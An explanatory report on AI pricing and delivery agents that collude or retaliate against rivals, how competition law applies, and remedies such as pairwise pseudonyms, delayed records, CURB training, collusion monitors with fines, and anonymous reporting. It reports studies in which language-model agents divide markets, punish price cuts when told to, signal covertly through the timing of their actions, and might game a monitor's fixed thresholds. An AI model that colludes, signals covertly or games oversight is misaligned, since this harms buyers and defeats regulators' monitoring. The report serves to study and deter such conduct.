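Competition law is much harder to apply to an agent that reads a public record and retaliates by itself. Anyone can read ERC-8004 feedback and many of the payments to registered agents. Suppose the charger agents never communicate. One of them works out from payments that a rival has sold chargers at $17, so it cuts its own price to $10 in the city where the rival has most of its buyers.

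Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, and under *Eastern States* a dealer acting alone may stop dealing with anyone. Nobody has circulated a blacklist. The developers built the registry to help strangers trust one another, so its existence is weak evidence of what the shops intended.

The punishment also looks like competition, because buyers in that city pay $10 instead of $20. A court that banned the price cut would make them pay more. Section 2 of the Sherman Act can apply to a single firm without an agreement, but only if the firm monopolises a market or tries to. That would be hard to show for a shop with a third of the sales.

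US courts can sometimes infer an agreement from behaviour that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. Courier B's behaviour in the earlier example might qualify, since B works only in Leeds and gives up profits there to punish an undercut in York that did it no harm. But a well-designed scheme makes punishment profitable, as in the model of Milgrom and colleagues. Each agent's owner could then argue that its agent was only pursuing its own interest, and the argument becomes more convincing the better the scheme works.

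EU law covers somewhat more conduct because a concerted practice requires less than an agreement. A concerted practice still requires direct or indirect contact between competitors, and firms may adapt to what they see others do. Under the Commission's guidelines, a genuinely public announcement by one firm is not usually a concerted practice.

Investigators might have more success examining earlier decisions, such as whether the shops agreed to join a registry that publishes every sale or to use the same company's pricing agent. The Willow Bridge settlement addresses the second possibility by barring Willow Bridge from agreeing with competitors, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that this reduces the risk of competitors coordinating their choice of software.

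An agent's instructions could also be evidence. Tran and Yu told one model to hold the monopoly price and punish any price cut. A similar instruction from a shop owner would be damaging in court, but it would show only what that owner wanted, and a prosecutor would still have to connect it to the other shops.

### New rules and warnings about agents

*AI and collusion* (March 2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), discusses how AI may affect coordination between firms. Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) reports that the CMA has identified four categories of collusion risk from algorithms and AI and is expanding its ability to investigate them. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

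The CMA has also warned that interacting AI agents could collude or exchange information even if the people behind them have made no explicit agreement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets*. The warning shows where the CMA may look for cases, but it does not change UK competition law, which still requires an agreement or a concerted practice.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that this applies even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance concerns consumer law, but a competition authority could be expected to take a similar view, in which case a shop owner would struggle to avoid liability by blaming the software. Holding the owner responsible for the agent would not help the authority in the charger example,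 where the difficulty is showing that the agent did anything illegal.

California is among the US states that have changed their laws. Its Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans the use of a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy. The term covers any method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The definition makes no exception for public data, so if several charger shops used a pricing agent that read a public registry, it could cover that agent.

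The California law also makes it easier to start a case. A complaint has to make an agreement plausible, but it does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The plaintiff must still prove the agreement to win.

The law separately bans coercing someone to adopt a price that a common algorithm recommends, even without a conspiracy. If several shops used the same agent and punished one that overrode its $20 recommendation, a court might regard the punishment as coercion. But if the punishment was a price cut, the court might consider it ordinary competition, however strongly it discouraged the other shop.

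A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function" for several owners. This comes closer to removing the need to prove that landlords agreed with one another, but the law covers only rented homes, so it would not apply to chargers or deliveries.

Market regulators can sometimes act without proving an agreement. The US swaps regulator, for example, banned name give-up without having to show that any particular dealers had conspired.

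## Ways to keep agents accountable without helping them collude

A customer whose parcel goes missing needs to find out which delivery agent had it and who owns that agent. The same information can help a cartel find a member that undercut it, so the risk of collusion depends largely on who can see the information.

### What lasting identifiers make possible

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because the law does not treat it as a person. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore propose linking agents to the people or companies behind them, as licence plates and vehicle registries link cars to drivers. They expect people to deal more readily with a stranger's agent if somebody must answer for it, just as passengers get into a stranger's car because the ride-hailing company has checked the driver's identity.

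Identifiers also help investigators connect small harms. Suppose an agent overcharges 10,000 customers by $5 each on a dozen platforms. Each platform sees a few minor complaints, and only a common identifier shows that the complaints concern the same agent. An agent can also split a harmful task among helper agents, each doing something harmless on its own. Chan and colleagues suggest that investigators could use identifiers to trace the helpers back to the agent that created them.

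Fraud is easier when one person can pose as many people. Chan and colleagues cite someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming software-generated music through fake accounts.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would allow an agent into a market only if it had an unforgeable cryptographic identifier, listed in a central directory and tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Any agents it helped to create would need one too. If an agent broke the rules, the market could revoke its credentials and freeze its assets. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would also deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

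Lasting identifiers can also help authorities fight cartels. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for signs of price-fixing among supposedly independent agents. An investigator who knew the owners could also discover that five competing charger listings belonged to one shop. Penalties work only if the offender cannot shed its identity. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a developer who, after "Model A" is penalized, releases a barely altered "Model A.1" with a clean record.

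Most of these benefits require someone to know who owns an agent, but rivals do not need to know. Tomašev and colleagues want a tamper-proof ledger so that overseers can trace a harmful outcome to its source. A ledger that only overseers could read would let them do this just as well as a public one.

### The case for changing or hiding names

Idowu and colleagues also recommend the opposite approach. To prevent stable partnerships between colluding agents, a platform could give agents pseudonyms that change over time. It could publish data late or only as averages, and regularly reshuffle which agents meet. It could also show each agent a different part of the market. An agent that saw something unexpected could not then tell whether a partner had deviated or merely had different information.

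These suggestions fit the theory of repeated games, but the paper collects ideas and does not test rotating names. Idowu and colleagues also recognise that one remedy can undermine another. Sanctions and leniency both need lasting identities. Leniency spares the first cartel member to confess, but an agent has little reason to confess if it can escape the penalty by starting again under a new name.

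The 21-agent delivery market shows how keeping agents accountable conflicts with preventing collusion. If the marketplace gives each agent a different name for every agent it meets, one agent might be "Falcon" to B and "Heron" to C. B recognises Falcon when they meet again but cannot warn C, who has never heard of Falcon. This raises the minimum discount factor for collusion from 0.5 to 0.952, because only the agent that was undercut can punish the offender.

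Suppose the same agents also subcontract deliveries to one another. Each can do the work or take the money and dump the parcels, with the same payoffs as before. Honest dealing then has the same two thresholds, so the change of names makes fraud and undercutting easier to get away with by the same amount.

Very patient agents could sustain both collusion and honest dealing even with pairwise names, so these names have more effect when the market contains thousands of agents or many of them soon leave. Even then, agents could respond to an undercut with a general price war, which doesn't require identifying who cut prices.

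### Where the law can help

Letting customers sue, for example over a stolen parcel, can replace some of the deterrence that public names provide. This doesn't help a cartel enforce collusion, because a cartel cannot take a member to court for breaking its agreement.

The law alone deters a fraud when

chance of being traced × penalty > gain from the fraud

Suppose an agent's owner can steal a parcel worth $200. If the victim has a 25% chance of tracing the owner, the penalty has to exceed $800 to deter the theft. If a registrar keeps the owner's identity on file and the chance rises to 80%, a penalty of just over $250 is enough.

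Legal penalties don't have to deter cheating on their own. In the 21-agent market, an agent that cheats gains 1 immediately. If δ is 0.9, the victim's own memory of the cheating reduces that agent's future profits by 0.45, so the expected legal penalty has to cover only the remaining 0.55.

Few customers would go to court over an $8 delivery, however. For small frauds, the marketplace would need to offer quick refunds and take the money from the agent's bond.

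### Five ways to limit what rivals can link

**Pairwise pseudonyms.** A registrar that knows each owner issues it a different name for each counterparty, as in the Falcon example. The owner always gets the same name for the same counterparty, so a cheat cannot return to its victim as a stranger. Customers cannot compare experiences, because each knows the agent by a different name. The registrar's files also become valuable to thieves, since a leak would let a cartel match all the names.

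This design suits private dealings better than public listings. If a charger is listed on a marketplace at $19.90, rivals can see the price whatever name the seller uses. A marketplace might try to show customers a lasting name for each seller and show rivals a new one each time, but a rival could pose as a customer, post a delivery job and see each bidder's lasting name and price.

**One identifier per market.** Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person a single identifier for each market, unrelated to the person's real name. A certificate provider would guarantee that nobody received a second one for the same market. Friedman and Resnick call these "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers and expect players who use them to cooperate as much as they would under their real names.

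If agents have a different identifier in each market, customers can still use the full reputation system within a market, but so can any cartel there. The separate identifiers make it harder to collude across markets. If couriers A and B had different identifiers in Leeds and York, for example, they would find it harder to retaliate in one city for an undercut in the other. They might still manage it, since in the earlier example even a modest chance of recognition was enough to deter an undercut.

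Somebody has to decide where one market ends and another begins. Friedman and Resnick discuss online support groups for people with illnesses, some of which had suffered from impostors. If several groups count as a single arena, an impostor expelled from one can be kept out of the rest. Treating all deliveries in the country as one market would protect customers similarly, but it would also reconnect the Leeds and York markets.

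Friedman and Resnick also consider charging for each new identifier. A fee lets others trust newcomers at once, but it excludes people who would gain little from joining. The fee also helps cartels as much as honest traders, because a member that cheats can't cheaply return under a new name.

**Identity disclosed only to authorities.** Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold owners' identities and reveal them when needed, much as an internet provider may give a customer's details to criminal investigators. Security breaches are a risk here too. Chan and colleagues add that even the threat of exposure can discourage whistleblowers and put people in danger.

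Even if an agent's owner is hidden, a cartel can recognise the agent by its public name and tell which members deviated. To prevent this, the marketplace would also have to change the agent's public name, perhaps for every deal. Fraud victims would then depend entirely on the intermediary to identify the agent.

The intermediary also needs strict rules about who can request an owner's identity. Chan and colleagues consider letting an agent's counterparties do so, but leave open who should qualify. If any complaint were enough, a cartel member could invent one to unmask a rival.

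**Proof of good standing.** An agent could present a certificate stating that it has no unresolved finding of fraud, without revealing its past customers or prices. Chan and colleagues discuss certificates for other properties, such as which tools an agent can use and how it handles sensitive information. A certificate of good standing would resemble the law merchant's file, from which a trader could learn only whether a partner had an unpaid judgment.

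If agents combine these certificates with pairwise pseudonyms, honest dealing again needs a δ of only 0.5, while collusion still needs 0.952. A proven fraudster loses its certificate, so every later partner can refuse to deal with it. An agent that undercuts a cartel keeps its certificate, and only the rivals it undercut can punish it.

The issuer must be able to establish what happened. If it upholds only half of genuine complaints, the threshold for honest dealing rises to about 0.67. It must also be honest and careful. Chan and colleagues describe how TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often failed to carry out the checks it claimed to make. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. Competing sellers should not control the issuer, because they could withdraw a certificate from a seller that cut its prices.

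**Late or averaged records.** A registry could publish individual dealings after a delay. Until an offence appears, only the victims know about it, so a deviator can keep undercutting agents it has not yet met. In the 21-agent market, it earns 2 from each new victim and nothing from an agent it has already undercut. If records appear k periods late, complying pays when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2 × (1 − (0.95δ)^(k+1)) / (1 − 0.95δ)

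The minimum discount factor δ rises from 0.5 with no delay to 0.87 with a delay of five periods and 0.92 with ten. The delay also hides fraud for just as long, so agents need the same patience to keep dealing honestly.

A registry could be more selective by publishing average prices alongside individual punctuality ratings. If one of 21 agents cuts its price from $10 to $8, the average falls by less than 10 cents, and no one can tell from the average who made the cut. Customers would still know which agents deliver on time, and they could get individual prices by asking for quotes. This would work best in large markets, where no seller can work out a rival's price from the average.

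| Design | What a rival can link | Who can find the owner | Minimum δ for honest dealing | Minimum δ for collusion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public identifier and record | All of an agent's dealings | The registry, and perhaps everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | A cartel can use the whole record |
| Pairwise pseudonyms | Its own dealings with the agent | The registrar | 0.952 | 0.952 | Customers cannot compare experiences |
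| One identifier per market | All dealings in that market | Nobody, from the identifier alone | 0.50 | 0.50, with less help from other markets | Fraudsters start afresh in other markets |
| New name for each deal, owner known to an intermediary | Nothing | Authorities | Depends on the law | No targeted punishment | Victims depend on the intermediary |
| Pairwise pseudonyms and proof of good standing | Its own dealings, and whether the agent is in good standing | The issuer | 0.50 if every fraud is proven | 0.952 | Everyone depends on the issuer |
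| Public record, ten periods late | All dealings, after the delay | The registry, and perhaps everyone | 0.92 | 0.92 | Fraudsters have time to find more victims |

The thresholds apply to the 21-agent market and account only for punishment aimed at the offender, not for general price wars or legal penalties. They also depend on the assumption that agents can recognise one another only by name.

### Recognising an agent without its name

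That last assumption may fail, because changing an agent's name would not hide its habits. It might always bid within two seconds, round its prices in an unusual way, favour jobs near its owner's depot, write in a recognisable style or keep using the same payment address. Idowu and colleagues make the related point that agents may get around restrictions on communication by signalling through the timing or order of their actions.

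Even unreliable recognition could help a cartel. If members shared a description of each offender's habits, and the offender's next rival recognised it one time in four, the minimum δ for collusion in the 21-agent market would fall from 0.952 to 0.80.

A marketplace could obscure some of these clues by opening all bids at the same moment, requiring a standard format, and routing payments through its own account. It would have more trouble disguising a delivery agent that serves only one neighbourhood. Before relying on rotating names, a marketplace could test whether another agent can match old and new names from bidding data alone.

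### Training agents not to retaliate

Instead of hiding who deviated, developers could train agents not to punish deviations. Sivachandran and Paleja propose a method called CURB for agents that learn by trial and error. In training, it lowers a seller's reward if the seller behaves differently after a rival cuts its price:

adjusted reward = profit − λ × TV

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the seller's pricing depends on what its rival did. It is half the sum, over all prices, of the absolute difference between the probability of that price after a rival's cut and its probability after no cut. It ranges from 0 (no reaction) to 1 (completely different prices).

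For example, suppose a seller charges either $20 or $10. It charges $20 nine times in ten when its rival has held its price, and two times in ten after its rival has cut its price. TV is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. With λ at 0.5, the seller's reward falls by 0.35, on a scale where 1 is its profit at the monopoly price.

Two sellers that always charge the monopoly price, regardless of what the other does, incur no penalty. CURB therefore also gives each seller invented experiences in which it cuts its price, nobody retaliates, and it makes more money. In the experiments, each seller received five of these every 100 periods.

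Sivachandran and Paleja measured profits on a scale from 0 for competition to 1 for full collusion. Two Q-learners scored 0.88 without CURB and about 0.003 with it when λ was 0.2. The penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences alone did almost nothing. With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring the score close to zero. In a separate test, they forced one seller to cut its price. A rival with ordinary training cut its price too, but a rival trained with the penalty did not react.

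Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that a strong enough penalty rules out collusion that depends on threats, though only for two sellers whose learning has settled. The proof requires the penalty strength λ to exceed the gap between a seller's highest and lowest possible profit in a period. In their pricing market, that gap is roughly one monopoly profit, so λ would have to be about 1 or more. The proof therefore does not cover the results at 0.2 and 0.5, though they are encouraging.

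CURB may also discourage useful reactions. If a rival finds a cheaper supplier and lowers its price, a competitive seller should often cut its price too. TV counts both that response and a punishment, because it does not measure whether the cut is larger than ordinary competition would produce.

Another difficulty is that the owner of a pricing agent has no reason to use CURB to train away a habit that raises profits. A marketplace could require CURB, but it would need access to each agent's training to check compliance. It could more easily run the forced-cut test on finished agents. The test would also cover language models, which may retaliate because they were instructed to.

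### A public record of sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, penalised collusion while the market was running instead of changing the agents' training. They used the two-good market of Lin and colleagues, in which pairs of language models often divided the goods between them. An automatic monitor checked for signs of collusion, such as each agent specialising in one good. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend an agent from the market.

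The rules were public, and a permanent log recorded every sanction. Each round, both agents received notices about their status and how to regain good standing. An agent that stopped dividing the market could earn credits that reduced its fines.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with no rules and with a ban on collusion in the agents' instructions. They ran 90 markets under each arrangement, using three models in different pairings, and rated collusion from 0 to 4.

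| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (rating 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment, however, a similar instruction lowered GPT-5 Mini's prices. The two experiments used different markets and wording, so a ban that works in one setting may fail in another.

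The sanctions follow the same logic as the earlier condition for fraud. They deter collusion if

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In Lin and colleagues' main setting, dividing the market earns each agent 1,800 a round, which is 356 more than competing. A first fine of 35% would take 630, so it deters collusion only if the monitor catches an agent at least 57% of the time. A fine of 100% needs a catch rate of just 20%.

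Agents in 81 of the 90 monitored runs received at least one warning or penalty. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The threat of penalties alone was therefore not enough, and most of the improvement came with active enforcement.

The results may overstate the benefit to buyers, because the collusion rating used the same two measures that the monitor penalised, specialisation and market dominance. Agents could improve their rating by making a little of both goods while still keeping prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests that buyers gained something, but the fines may account for part of that fall.

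In a larger market, a public sanctions log could also help agents find partners with a history of collusion. It would show which agents had recently earned credits for competing again, and a cartel might treat those credits as evidence of deviation. The experiment could not test this because it had only two sellers, who could already see each other's output. The enforcer needs lasting identities to apply rising fines, but it could send each notice privately and publish only totals.

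### Protecting agents that report a cartel

Leniency programmes give cartel members a reason to report one another. Idowu and colleagues cite the European truck cartel, in which MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel to the European Commission. An AI marketplace could offer a similar deal to the first agent that provides useful evidence.

Idowu and colleagues also describe a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 to protect an agent that simply cuts its price. If other agents retaliate, a regulator guarantees that agent's revenue. In the charger market, a shop could cut its price knowing that a price war in its home city would not hurt it. Ideally, the guarantee would end the collusion without the regulator having to pay. But the regulator would have to distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition, and sellers might take turns colluding and cutting prices to collect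 the money.

Cartel members may also punish an agent for reporting them. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which agents can report collusion anonymously. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. If a report proves correct, the reporter receives the deposits of the agents it exposed. The reporter puts down a second deposit, which it loses if the accusation is false.

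The system hides the reporter's identity with a ring signature, a digital signature that shows that someone in a group signed a message without showing who. The reward goes to a payment address that the reporter uses only once. Even the system's manager does not learn who made the report.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of ten agents sharing tasks, in which groups of two to five could collude to take the best jobs or block others. The agents ran on models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. With no deposit, all of them colluded. Larger deposits reduced collusion, and removing other parts of the system increased it:

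| Part removed | Model | Deposit | Collusion with the full system | Collusion without that part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | DeepSeek | 1,000 | 63% | 85% |
| Reward for reporting | GPT | 500 | 53% | 67% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the first result to the agents' fear of retaliation. The tasks did not involve selling to customers, so the exact rates are weak evidence about price-fixing, but the effect is in the direction the theory predicts.

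A ring signature protects a reporter less well from its own partners than from outsiders. An outsider who knows only that one of ten agents signed has a 10% chance of guessing which. But a report containing details that only the cartel knew must have come from a member. In a cartel of three, a member that didn't report can rule itself out, which leaves two suspects, and in a cartel of two it knows who reported.

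The deposits might also have to be very large. Liu and colleagues require the reward to be at least as large as the reporter's profit from continuing to collude. A charger shop that expects to earn $1,000 a week from the cartel indefinitely, and discounts the future at 5% a year, values the cartel at about $1.04 million. If the reward came from the deposits of two other members, each deposit would have to be about $520,000. If the market had a 2% chance of disappearing each week, about $24,000 each would be enough. A smaller deposit might also work if each shop feared that another would report first.

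Anonymous reporting still requires someone to know who the agents are. Reports would deter an owner less if it could abandon its deposit and rejoin cheaply under a new name. The manager therefore needs to link each deposit to an owner and keep a record of the owners it has excluded, but it can do both without giving agents a lasting public name.
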